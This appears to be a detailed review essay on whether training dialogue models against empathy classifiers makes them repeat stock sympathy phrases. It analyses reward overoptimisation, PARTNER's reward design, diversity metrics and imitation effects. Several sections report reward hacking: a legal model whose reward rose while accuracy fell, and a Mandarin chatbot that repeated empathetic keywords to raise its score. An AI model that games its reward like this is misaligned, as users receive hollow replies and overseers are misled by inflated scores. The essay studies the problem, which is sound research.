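Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues reserve the label for policies that actively manipulate the measure. The derivation above applies even to a policy that has no aims and no knowledge of the classifier, so the label doesn't fit here, although a training reward does resemble a bounty.

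### What happens to quality as the score rises?

The derivation predicts the score but not the quality of the replies. Gao and colleagues measured how score and quality diverge, though not for empathy. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

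Gao and colleagues optimised with PPO and with best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·ln d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

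Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that true quality has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the training reward rose. The logged KL was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legalese and were 86 words longer on average. Accuracy on a larger test of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. Quality can also stay flat while the score rises. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose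 from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely.

The effect of raising an empathy score probably depends on the starting model. A model that only gives advice may well improve when it adds a line of sympathy, then get worse once sympathy displaces everything else. A model that already opens most replies with "I'm so sorry" has less to gain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a possible end state in which the model concentrates probability on a narrow set of safe, unhelpful replies.

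How far a reward can safely be optimised also depends on how much data it was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this form fitted the peak gold score much better than growth proportional to M or √M, though with the smallest reward model it was hard to distinguish from log M.

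More data would not necessarily fix the problem with stock phrases. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, each reply has one fixed true reward, and the message determines only which replies are available. The labels may be noisy, but they reflect that reward. Giving full marks to "That must be terrible" is a different kind of error, and collecting more such labels would only teach the classifier to reward the phrase more reliably.

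### What would block the incentive?

A classifier that properly used the person's message would stop rewarding "I'm so sorry to hear that" as a reply to good news. That would be an improvement, but most messages to a support system are unhappy, and the stock phrase suits those. To stop favouring stock phrases, the classifier would also have to score a reply that describes the person's particular situation above "That must be terrible". The EPITOME scale doesn't allow this because both replies already get the top score of 2.

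If stock replies start out five times as common as equally rewarded specific ones, a bonus for specificity must exceed β × ln 5 for the specific replies to become more common. That is 1.6 points with β = 1 and 3.2 with β = 2, so a stronger penalty means a larger bonus is needed to overcome the starting model's tendency toward stock replies.

A strong penalty limits the growth of stock phrases. In the invented example, β = 6 would hold the stock reply to 17%. But no value of β would bring it below its starting share of 10%. The same penalty also holds back improvements, a problem Miao and colleagues raise about KL penalties in general. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, because maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse.

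The ceiling on the score also offers some protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. A score that stops at 6 rules this out, but it doesn't prevent the milder failure in the example.

Rewarding replies for matching a target level, instead of for scoring as high as possible, changes the incentive more. If the target for a message is a strong emotional reaction and nothing else, "I'm so sorry to hear that" meets it exactly. Adding "That must be terrible. What happened?" lowers the reward, so training no longer favours putting all three sentences in every reply. But a sentence of sympathy written for this particular person earns the same reward as the stock phrase, so which one the model uses depends on which the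 starting model was already more likely to produce.

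## What happened when systems were trained to raise the score?

If the formula for training under a KL penalty holds in practice, training on an empathy score should make stock phrases more common. No one seems to have tested this directly by training a dialogue model on an empathy classifier's score alone and counting its stock phrases before and after. The systems built so far combine the score with other rewards, and their developers mostly report averages and a few sample replies. These reports include signs of less varied language and one clear case of reward hacking, but no collapse onto a single reply.

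### PARTNER and its reward

The most detailed evidence comes from PARTNER, a system Sharma and colleagues presented in 2021. It takes a message and a volunteer's reply from TalkLife and edits the reply to make it more empathic. In an example from the paper, someone writes that they can't deal with their bipolar disorder, and a volunteer answers, "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" PARTNER's rewrite drops "Don't worry!" and adds "Being manic is no fun. It's scary!" and "I'm sorry to hear this is troubling you."

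Each edit involves four steps.

1. A language model adapted from GPT-2 reads the message and two consecutive sentences of the reply.
2. It chooses one of six options: insert a sentence in one of three positions, replace one of the two sentences, or stop.
3. It writes the new sentence.
4. Four scorers rate the result. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the model according to how the reward compares with the average of the previous 100.

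The EPITOME classifier had influenced the model before this training began. For a "warm start", Sharma and colleagues took replies containing a sentence that scored at least 2, deleted that sentence, and trained the model to restore it.

The reward is a weighted sum of four terms. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for each and kept the best combination.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
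|---|---|---|
| Change in empathy | The EPITOME total (0 to 6) after the edit, minus the total before | 1.0 |
| Fluency | 1 divided by the reply's perplexity | 10.0 |
| Coherence | How likely the new sentence is to belong with its neighbours | 0.1 |
| Mutual information | How well the message and the reply predict each other | 0.1 |

The training objective has no KL penalty, so keeping the replies sensible depends on the other three terms. Of these, the mutual-information term is meant to stop the system from answering everyone with "That must have been really hard for you".

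This term is the average of the log-probability of the reply given the message and that of the message given the reply. A second language model, which predicts messages from replies, provides the message's log-probability. If a reply mentions listings that don't allow pets, a message about a flat and a dog becomes much easier to predict. The reply "That must have been really hard for you" hardly narrows down the message.

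We can use Bayes' rule to see what the average rewards. If the two language models are consistent with each other, the term for a given message equals

log[p(reply | message)/p(reply)] + ½ log p(reply) + a constant.

The ratio is high when a reply suits this message much better than it suits other messages. But ½ log p(reply) is higher for common replies, so among replies that ignore the message, the term favours the most common ones.

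Suppose a stock reply has a probability of one in a thousand whatever the message, while a specific reply has a probability of one in a billion overall but one in ten thousand given the message it answers. The mutual-information term is then 4.6 higher for the specific reply, which adds 0.46 to the reward after weighting. The stock reply about the flat scored 5 on the EPITOME scale and the specific one scored 4, so the stock reply would still have the higher total on these two terms. A more distinctive reply could score higher than the stock one, but the mutual-information term doesn't guarantee that specific replies will.

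The fluency term could favour stock phrases, because familiar sentences tend to have low perplexity. With the term weighted at 10, reducing perplexity from 10 to 5 adds one point to the reward, as much as one level of empathy. PARTNER doesn't seem to have gained much this way, since its average perplexity rose from 7.19 to 7.36 during reinforcement learning.

### PARTNER before and after reinforcement learning

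Sharma and colleagues also tested the model after the warm start and two versions each trained without one reward term. The table below includes two measures of diversity. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a set of replies divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the same total. Specificity is the similarity between numerical representations of the message and the reply. BLEU measures how much the wording of the replies overlaps with experts' rewrites.

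| Version | Gain in empathy score | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Specificity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 0.75 | 0.0816 | 0.4238 | 0.9027 | 0.1281 |
| Full PARTNER | 1.64 | 0.0659 | 0.3807 | 0.9052 | 0.1391 |
| Without mutual information | 1.61 | 0.0674 | 0.3859 | 0.9045 | 0.1297 |
| Without coherence | 1.61 | 0.0663 | 0.3844 | 0.9055 | 0.1335 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy score, while distinct-1 (the proportion of unique words) fell by 19% and distinct-2 (the proportion of unique word pairs) fell by 10%. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it fits the prediction that raising the score narrows the language, though the effect is moderate.

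Longer replies could also explain some of the drop, because both measures tend to fall as a text gets longer and words recur. Sharma and colleagues don't report reply lengths for the two stages, but the amount of editing relative to the original reply fell slightly, from 1.03 to 0.97, so there is little reason to think the replies became much longer.

The rewriting task probably hides some repetition. If PARTNER only inserted sentences, about half of the words in a typical rewritten reply would still come from the volunteer, and those words would keep the diversity figures up even if the inserted sentences were all alike. Inserting the same sentence every time would probably still have reduced distinct-2 by much more than 10%, but a habit of opening with "It's hard" or "That's awful" might barely change it.

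Removing the mutual-information term slightly raised diversity and lowered specificity by 0.0007. For comparison, when human raters compared PARTNER with one of the weaker systems, a specificity difference of 0.05 accompanied a 90% preference. There is better evidence that the term helped BLEU, since removing it undid most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. But the table gives no margins of error, and differences this small might not recur in a second training run.

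So the mutual-information term is probably not what kept PARTNER from settling on the single reply its developers had feared. More plausibly, PARTNER avoided this because it keeps much of the volunteer's text and can stop editing. No version of PARTNER tests either explanation, and none uses the empathy reward alone.

### What the experts preferred

Six graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of rewrites of the same reply and chose which was more empathic, which was more fluent and which was more specific. They judged 50 to 100 examples for each system compared with PARTNER. They preferred PARTNER to all four outside systems for empathy and specificity, but found one of the four, DialoGPT, more fluent.

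PARTNER won about 55% of the empathy comparisons against the versions that lacked the coherence or mutual-information term, and the paper reports p < 0.01 for this result. But if each example counted once, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the test must have used more than one judgement per example or a different method.

The experts had also rewritten 180 replies, and their rewrites beat PARTNER's in 80 to 90% of comparisons on empathy, fluency and specificity. PARTNER's wins were mostly cases where the expert had left the reply unchanged. Trained raters therefore preferred PARTNER's higher-scoring replies to those of the other systems, but human experts still did much better. Sharma and colleagues give no separate preference figure for PARTNER against its warm start, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning improved the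 replies by as much as the doubled gain in score suggests.

PARTNER's sample rewrites are only slightly more specific than "I'm so sorry to hear that". When one person wrote about taking friends' criticism too personally, PARTNER added "It's hard when you're with such people and they are being like that". The words "such people" and "like that" refer to the message without repeating any detail from it, so the sentence would fit a complaint about colleagues or parents equally well. A volunteer had replied "What happened between you two?" to someone afraid of having lost two friends. PARTNER added "That's awful" before the question and "What caused you to break?" after it, which asks for much the same information.

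Even an edit that the developers consider good can be a stock phrase. In a shorter 2022 account, Sharma and colleagues illustrate the system with a message about a puppy's death. The inserted sentence is "I know how heartbreaking this must have been", which recognises the loss but would suit any bereavement.

### High scores for nearly identical replies

Sharma and colleagues compared PARTNER with four other systems. DialoGPT is a general dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, and MIME is another dialogue model that mimics the other person's emotion. The latent sequence model was designed to change the style of a text, and BART is a general model for turning one text into another. The systems differ in their relation to the classifier and in whether they received the volunteer's reply.

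| System | Role of the EPITOME classifier in training | Receives the volunteer's reply | Gain in empathy score | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | None | No | 0.47 | 0.1334 |
| MIME | None | No | 1.21 | 0.0198 |
| Latent sequence model | Labelled the training data | Yes | 0.97 | 0.0002 |
| BART | Selected the sentences to restore | Yes | −0.06 | 0.3945 |
| PARTNER | Selected the sentences to restore, then supplied the reward | Yes | 1.64 | 0.3807 |

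The latent sequence model produced only two different word pairs per 10,000 words. A system that only ever wrote "I'm sorry to hear that", which has four word pairs in five words, would have to repeat it 4,000 times to reach a figure that low. In the paper's samples, the model gave exactly this reply to both the person who feared losing two friends and someone who felt that nobody cared about their existence.

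Yet these replies raised the empathy score by 0.97, as the table shows. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. "I'm sorry to hear that" scores 2 under the EPITOME rules, and the average TalkLife reply scored 1.09. If the test replies were similar to that average, replacing all of them with this sentence would raise the score by about 0.91.

Some of the repetition may have occurred within individual replies. The latent sequence model's edits amounted to almost eight times the length of the original reply, so some outputs must have been long. Distinct-2 doesn't distinguish repetition within one reply from repetition across many.

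MIME gained even more, with about one twentieth of PARTNER's diversity. (The paper's text gives the difference as 86%, but the figures in its table work out to 95%.) MIME's samples include "That is awful, i am sorry to hear that" and, in reply to the person worried about losing friends, "That is a good thing to do". Sharma and colleagues describe DialoGPT's replies as variations on "I'm sorry you..." followed by "I hope you...".

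The comparison is strong evidence that the classifier gives high scores to nearly identical replies, but it is not evidence that optimising the score caused the repetition. MIME's training did not use the classifier, and systems trained only to imitate human replies can be very repetitive too. The latent sequence model learned from data that the classifier had labelled, but it was not rewarded for higher scores.

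The five systems do not show a steady trade-off between score and diversity. PARTNER has the largest gain and the second-highest diversity. BART has the highest diversity but no gain, although it was trained on the same pairs used for PARTNER's warm start. Comparing PARTNER's diversity with MIME's is somewhat unfair, because MIME had to write whole replies while PARTNER could keep the volunteer's sentences.

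### Repeated words in a Mandarin chatbot

A clearer case of reward hacking comes from a chatbot that guides people through a self-help therapy in Mandarin. In *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, Law, Hu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a Chinese version of GPT-2 to rewrite the chatbot's prepared lines more empathically. Their empathy classifier scores each line on its own and was trained on 1,100 rewritten lines that people had rated from 0 to 2. The reward is the classifier's raw output for "highly empathic", before conversion into a probability, so unlike the EPITOME total, it has no fixed maximum.

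Two other terms reward the model for preserving the meaning of the original line and for fluency. The fluency term penalizes every repeated word, except very common ones such as "the". When Law and colleagues removed this penalty, the model exploited the rewards by repeating keywords and empathetic words.

This is direct evidence that a language model can learn to raise an empathy reward through wording alone. But the developers report it in one sentence, without counts or examples, and they link the behaviour to the reward for meaning as well as the one for empathy. The repetition also differed from the kind PARTNER's developers feared. The deduction applies to words repeated within a line, so a model could put "I'm so sorry to hear that" in every line without incurring it.

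Participants in five-day trials rated the finished chatbot, whose lines the researchers had checked by hand. Among those who used the version trained with reinforcement learning, 85% agreed that it came across as highly empathic, compared with 86% for a version that used the same classifier in ordinary supervised training. The two versions differed more on naturalness (96% against 77%) and engagement (85% against 93%), but these gaps are uncertain because the groups of participants were small and separate. No version was trained without the classifier, so the ratings can't show what the empathy reward contributed.

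### Questions and paraphrases from a five-part reward

In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2 to write a therapist's next line, using data from the television series *In Treatment*, in which actors play therapists and patients. The reward combines text quality, a suitable emotion label, relevance to the patient's words, empathy and positive sentiment. Empathy has a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 4.8, and its classifier takes only the reply as input.

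Zhang and Ive inspected the results and found that the model often responded with questions. It asked a patient with flashbacks from an accident, "Do you want to talk about it?" The question is generic, although the researchers write that every response addressed specific keywords in the patient's message.

The model also sometimes repeated the patient's words. When a patient said that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, it answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that the relevance term had too much weight. That seems likely, because the term measures how similar the reply is to the patient's message, and an exact copy would get the maximum score. The term was intended to prevent generic replies but may have encouraged another kind of formulaic reply.

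None of this isolates the effect of the empathy classifier. Zhang and Ive don't show replies from the same model before reinforcement learning, and they give no counts of questions or measures of diversity. Therapists, including those on television, ask many questions, so the model could have picked up the habit from its training data. Reinforcement learning made little difference to the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, a language model that rated 100 replies from each version on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.66 before reinforcement learning and 1.72 after it.

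### Rewards that don't simply pay for more empathy

Some systems with an "empathy reward" don't test whether training for a higher empathy score produces formulaic sympathy. In *Empathetic Persuasion*, Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained a model to persuade people to donate to charity. Its empathy reward is highest when the reply has the same emotion label as the human reply in the data, so adding sympathy where the human reply had none would lower the reward.

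In *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand*, Mishra, Priya and Ekbal (2023) used reinforcement learning with eight reward terms to train a counselling system, PAL. Six of the terms compare the politeness or empathy of PAL's replies with those of human counsellors, and another penalises word overlap with its own previous reply. Human evaluators rated PAL's non-repetitiveness from 1 to 5. Its rating rose from 3.10 before reinforcement learning to 3.68 after it on one dataset, and from 2.95 to 3.37 on the other. A version trained with all rewards set to zero reached only 3.19 and 3.04, so the rewards seem to have caused most of the improvement.

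This shows that reinforcement learning with an empathy classifier doesn't have to make a system more repetitive. The responses of Ma and colleagues' model also became more diverse when it was rewarded for matching human levels of empathy. But PAL's overlap penalty covers only consecutive replies in one conversation, so it wouldn't stop the system from giving the same phrase to every client. The evaluators didn't rate a version without that penalty, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the other rewards. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that PAL sometimes asks too many questions and may become repetitive after several very short answers such as "Yes" or "I don't know".

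*Empathy-R1* (2025) rewards higher empathy using a scorer that evaluates each answer together with the question. The scorer was trained on examples that treat a professional counsellor's answer to the question as the good one. A stock phrase would therefore raise the score only to the extent that the scorer had failed to learn which answers belong with which questions. A second reward checks whether the model wrote out its reasoning in a set format before answering.

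### Steering a model towards empathy

Researchers can also try to raise an empathy score without training, by changing a model's internal activity while it writes. Jisun recorded this activity as three language models read 100 exchanges with a strong emotional reaction and 100 with none. For each model, Jisun calculated the difference between the average activity for the two sets, which is called a direction. Jisun then added this direction to the activity at one layer while the model answered 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional, and scored the answers with the retrained EPITOME classifier.

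| Model | Change in emotional reactions | Change in interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.05 | −0.03 |

Both scales run from 0 to 2, and the figures are for the strongest setting. The rise in Qwen is about a quarter of the normal gap between its answers to emotional and neutral prompts. In Llama, the interpretation score fell more than the emotional reaction score rose. Only the change in Gemma's interpretation score is too small to distinguish from chance.

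Interpretations fell, as would be expected if expressions of feeling replaced expressions of understanding, but this is weak evidence of such a replacement because this classifier is poor at telling degrees of understanding apart. Jisun also notes that the higher emotional score could come from more emotional language without more empathy. Six volunteers compared steered and unsteered answers from Qwen. They preferred the steered answer in 13 judgements and the unsteered one in 16, and found no difference in the other 19. But the same volunteers did little better than chance on test pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, so their judgements are weak evidence about whether steering improved the answers.

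Jisun doesn't count stock phrases, but it prints two answers to a person whose sibling had stopped talking to them after an argument. The answers come from different steering conditions and share few words. One begins "I'm so sorry to hear that you're going through this." The other begins "I can sense the pain in your voice", although the person had only typed a message. GPT-4o gave the two answers nearly identical ratings. Low word overlap can therefore hide that two replies use the same formula. Distinct-n has the same problem, because a system that replaced one stock phrase with a dozen interchangeable ones would appear more diverse.

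## How much of the formula comes from the training data?

Dialogue systems also repeat "I'm so sorry to hear that" when they are trained without a reward from an empathy classifier. MIME had no such reward and was one of the most repetitive systems in PARTNER's comparison. A classifier reward may therefore amplify an existing pattern, and the obvious place to look for that pattern is in the human replies these systems imitate.

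### What people wrote in EmpatheticDialogues

Many empathetic dialogue systems learn from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset that Rashkin, Smith and colleagues collected from 810 crowdworkers in the United States for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). One worker took an emotion word from a set of 32, described a time they had felt that way, and then told a second worker about it in a chat. The second worker, the listener, was told to be empathetic but saw neither the emotion word nor the description.

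The 24,850 conversations average just over four messages, so a typical listener wrote two replies, the first after a single message from a stranger. "I'm sorry to hear that" and "What happened?" are reasonable replies in that position. One of the paper's two sample conversations contains "I'm sorry to hear that."

The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, so a fairly small group wrote much of the data, and any phrases they favored would be over-represented. *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement* (Debnath and Conlan, 2023) reports that listeners averaged 11.6 tokens per message, compared with 18.8 for the people telling the stories. Debnath and Conlan also object that no one has validated the exchanges as empathetic.

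No one seems to have published a count of "sorry to hear that" in the dataset. The closest figure comes from *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020), in which an expert labeled every listener sentence in 160 conversations, 20 for each of eight emotions. Of the 521 sentences, 24.4% ask a question, 22.5% acknowledge what the speaker said, and 5.4% express sympathy (the paper's example is "So sorry to hear that").

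That makes 28 sentences of sympathy. Only four of the eight emotions (anger, fear, sadness and disgust) are clearly unpleasant, and they account for 80 conversations. If all 28 sentences come from those conversations, there is about one for every three. Sympathy is therefore common in the data but far from universal, and the sympathy category also includes wordings other than the formula.

### Counting templates

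Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, who ran the insertion test on the EPITOME classifier, later examined what systems learn from these conversations. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (2024) surveyed 21 systems and analysed the nine that used EmpatheticDialogues and had public code. The paper describes these systems as trained on examples, often with added emotion labels or common-sense knowledge, and mentions no empathy reward. Each system answered the same 5,255 prompts from the test data.

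Lee and colleagues find repeated phrases by "folding" a system's replies into templates. Their small example starts with the replies "I am so sorry to hear that", "I am so sorry, stay strong" and "I am so sorry to hear the news".

1. Every sequence of two or more words gets a score, its length multiplied by the number of times it occurs. "I am" scores 2 × 3 = 6 and "I am so sorry" scores 4 × 3 = 12. ("I am so sorry to hear" also scores 12, but the example uses the shorter sequence.)
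2. A placeholder, here A, replaces the chosen sequence everywhere. The replies become "A to hear that", "A, stay strong" and "A to hear the news".
3. The procedure repeats, with A treated as a word. "A to hear" now has the highest score, 3 × 2 = 6, and becomes B. This leaves "B that", "A, stay strong" and "B the news".
4. Folding stops when no sequence occurs more than once.

The three replies produce three templates. Folding is reversible, so only identical replies share a template, and the number of templates equals the number of different whole replies. A second figure reflects the reuse of phrases. Lee and colleagues arrange the templates in a tree, where templates with the same beginning share a branch, and calculate the proportion of nodes that are placeholders.

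| Source of replies | Templates | Placeholders as a share of the tree | Different first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5,201 | 13% | 407 |
| Original system by Rashkin and colleagues | 2,614 | 39% | 37 |
| MoEL | 984 | 54% | 20 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 27% | 17 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 23% | 759 |
| CEM | 795 | 52% | 23 |
| KEMP | 925 | 50% | 10 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 35% | 25 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 51% | 23 |
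| CARE | 1,921 | 47% | 21 |

People almost never wrote the same reply twice, but CEM, KEMP and SEEK, three systems from 2021 and 2022, used each reply for five to seven prompts on average. So systems can become very formulaic without being rewarded for empathy.

The training data can't be the whole explanation. All nine systems learned from the same conversations, yet their template counts range from 795 to 4,795. Five of the eight later systems produced fewer templates than the original one. The differences must come from the systems' design, their training, or the way they choose a reply.

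### Why MIME looks diverse here

MIME has almost as many templates as the human listeners, yet its distinct-2 in PARTNER's comparison was only 0.0198. Lee and colleagues don't discuss this, but the two measures count different things. A system that recombines a small stock of phrases would do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a system has ten openings, ten middles and ten endings, each four words long. It can combine them into 1,000 different replies, enough to use a different template for each of 1,000 prompts. Those replies contain 12,000 words but at most 290 different word pairs: 90 inside the thirty parts and 200 where two parts meet. Dividing 290 by 12,000 gives a Distinct-2 of about 0.024, close to MIME's figure.

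MIME's 17 different first words fit this account. It's only a partial test, because the two papers gave MIME different messages, and distinct-2 also tends to fall as the number of replies grows. Still, a high template count is weak evidence against formulaic sympathy, because "I'm so sorry to hear that, I hope you feel better" and "I'm so sorry to hear that, I hope it gets better" count as two templates.

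Neither measure records how specific a reply is, so Lee and colleagues measure that separately, by how rare its words are. For a word that occurs in c of R replies, they take log(R/c) and rescale it so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. A reply's specificity is the average over its words.

Suppose that in 5,000 replies, the most common word occurs in every reply and the rarest occurs in one. If "sorry" occurs in 1,000 replies, it scores 0.19, and if "landlord" occurs in 5, it scores 0.81. All nine systems were less specific than the human listeners on this measure. Most of the later systems scored within 0.005 of the original one, and four scored below it.

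This specificity score doesn't depend on the message being answered, so "landlord" would score the same 0.81 in a reply about a bereavement. The score can show that the systems prefer common words, but not that their replies fit the messages badly. The specificity figure reported for PARTNER comes from a different measure.

### Why imitation favours safe replies

Most of these systems are trained to maximise the likelihood of human replies, yet they often don't reproduce human habits in the same proportions. This is partly because of how replies are selected after training.

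Suppose 1,000 people answer similar unhappy messages. Fifty write "I'm sorry to hear that", and the other 950 each write a different reply. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would give the stock phrase a probability of 5% and each of the other replies 0.1%. A system that draws replies at random according to these probabilities uses the phrase 5% of the time, as people do, but one that always picks the most probable reply uses it every time. Many dialogue systems approximate the second method with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies as it writes.

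Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found the same pattern with "I don't know". The phrase occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in their film-subtitle data, but it was the model's top answer to "What are you doing?", "How old are you?" and even "what is your name". For the name question, its average log-probability was −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". There are many possible names, and each gets only a small part of the probability.

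Li and colleagues then kept the same model and changed only the rule for choosing a reply. They took the model's most probable replies and re-ranked them with a second model that estimated how well each reply predicted the message. On Twitter conversations, distinct-2 rose from 0.107 to 0.270. PARTNER's mutual-information term uses the same idea, but during training.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, argue that the training objective is also to blame. They split the log-probability of a reply y to a message x into two parts, where S is the set of words in the reply:

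log p(y | x) = log p(S | x) + log p(y | S, x)

The first part is the choice of words. A sentence has only a few good translations, but a message can have many good replies with little in common. The model must spread its probability over all of them, and the words that many replies share get the most. The second part is the order of the words. Wu and colleagues show that, for replies that aren't universal, training this part is roughly the same as training log p(y | S), which doesn't involve the message, so the model mainly learns to arrange likely words grammatically. Their derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as that every informative message has the same number of good replies, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

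A chatbot can use a stock phrase far more often than the people whose replies it was trained on. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, trained a chatbot to respond politely when someone objects to an offensive remark it has made. They trained it purely to imitate crowdworkers' replies, 2% of which contain "I'm sorry, I". On the test conversations, the chatbot's five most common replies all contained that phrase and made up 85% of its output.

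These phrases are apologies, not sympathy. People also apologised in other words, such as "I am sorry for", so the chatbot exaggerated this one wording more than it exaggerated apologising in general. It also used beam search, and Ung and colleagues expect that sampling would give more varied replies. Still, this is a clear case of a phrase becoming more than forty times as common without any reward.

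Chatbots also use generic questions more often than people do. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) compares a chatbot's side of 100 conversations with an equal number of human messages. The chatbot used the sequence "Do you have" 110 times and people used it 6 times; for "What do you", the counts were 57 and 6. After unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of overused sequences, the chatbot's counts fell to 60 and 20. The remaining gap suggests that this overuse is hard to train away, even when the training targets it directly.

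### Does this apply to large language models?

Most of this evidence comes from older or smaller systems. Current assistants usually sample their replies, which should remove the part of the problem caused by always choosing the most probable one. However, *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) found that sampling made little difference to grammatical repetition, measured as sequences of parts of speech that recur across a model's texts, such as "verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun". When the language model OLMo-7B summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-part sequence whatever the sampling settings, compared with 46% of human summaries.

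OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could look there for the origin of these patterns. About 75% of the patterns were among the common sequences in a sample of the pre-training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model had learned the patterns by its first saved checkpoint, long before anyone trained it on human preferences.

This supports the view that later training builds on existing habits, but a grammatical pattern is much more abstract than a stock phrase. The pattern's presence in the training data also doesn't explain why the model uses it more often than people do. The same question arises for sympathy. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that a single template fits 60 to 83% of the replies by three language models but only 6.4% of human replies.

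### How to separate the data from the reward

To settle the question directly, researchers could train one starting model with and without the empathy reward and count the stock phrases in both versions' replies to the same messages. Juzek and Ward (2025) made a similar comparison for scientific English in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on human preferences, continue 9,853 research abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4.

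The percentages for the rarest words are unreliable, since 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole sample. The second version of Llama had also been through instruction tuning and safety training, so preference training may not be the only cause. Juzek and Ward therefore tested the preference itself by asking participants to choose between abstracts with many and few of the favoured words. Participants picked the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. The people who supply the ratings could easily fail to notice a preference that small.

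A test for sympathy would need a third version of the model, trained with every reward term except empathy, because a fluency reward can also favour familiar sentences. All versions would have to generate replies by the same method. The count should group close variants, so that swapping "I'm sorry to hear that" for "I'm sorry you're going through this" doesn't look like progress. It should also include human replies to the same messages.

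In the earlier example, an empathy reward raised a stock phrase from 20% of replies to 65%. If people use that phrase in only 5% of their replies, imitation had already multiplied its odds by 4.75 before the reward multiplied them by another 7.4. The effects of data and reward multiply like this if the formula for training under a KL penalty holds. The same reward would then raise the phrase from 1% of replies to only about 7%, so cleaning up the training data could help even if the reward stayed the same.

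PARTNER's published results can't provide real figures, because they include no phrase counts and the classifier had already influenced the warm start. The model built by Ma and colleagues is a cleaner starting point, because it first learned from human replies without a classifier. They also tested their method on a second dataset, from two Reddit forums, one for happy news and one for getting things off one's chest. Phrase counts for both datasets, before and after training with the reward, would show how much the result depends on whose replies the model first imitated. But they rewarded the model for matching the human level of empathy, so the experiment would still have to be repeated with a reward for higher scores.

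## Do classifier scores agree with human ratings?

The EPITOME classifier agrees fairly well with the annotators who learned its rules. A reader who has never seen those rules, or the person the reply was written for, may judge it differently. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings from support seekers and relied instead on psychotherapy research, which they say shows a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes.

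Ma and colleagues published a classifier-based score and human ratings for the same systems, including EmpRL, the model they trained to match the empathy of human replies.

### EmpRL's reward

No person labels the human reply that EmpRL has to match. The three classifiers assign its levels and then judge the generated reply against them. If a classifier gives the generated reply a probability p of being at the human reply's level, the loss L for that mechanism is −ln p. The reward combines the losses for emotional reactions (ER), interpretations (IP) and explorations (EX):

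R = exp[−(L_ER + L_IP + L_EX)] = p_ER × p_IP × p_EX

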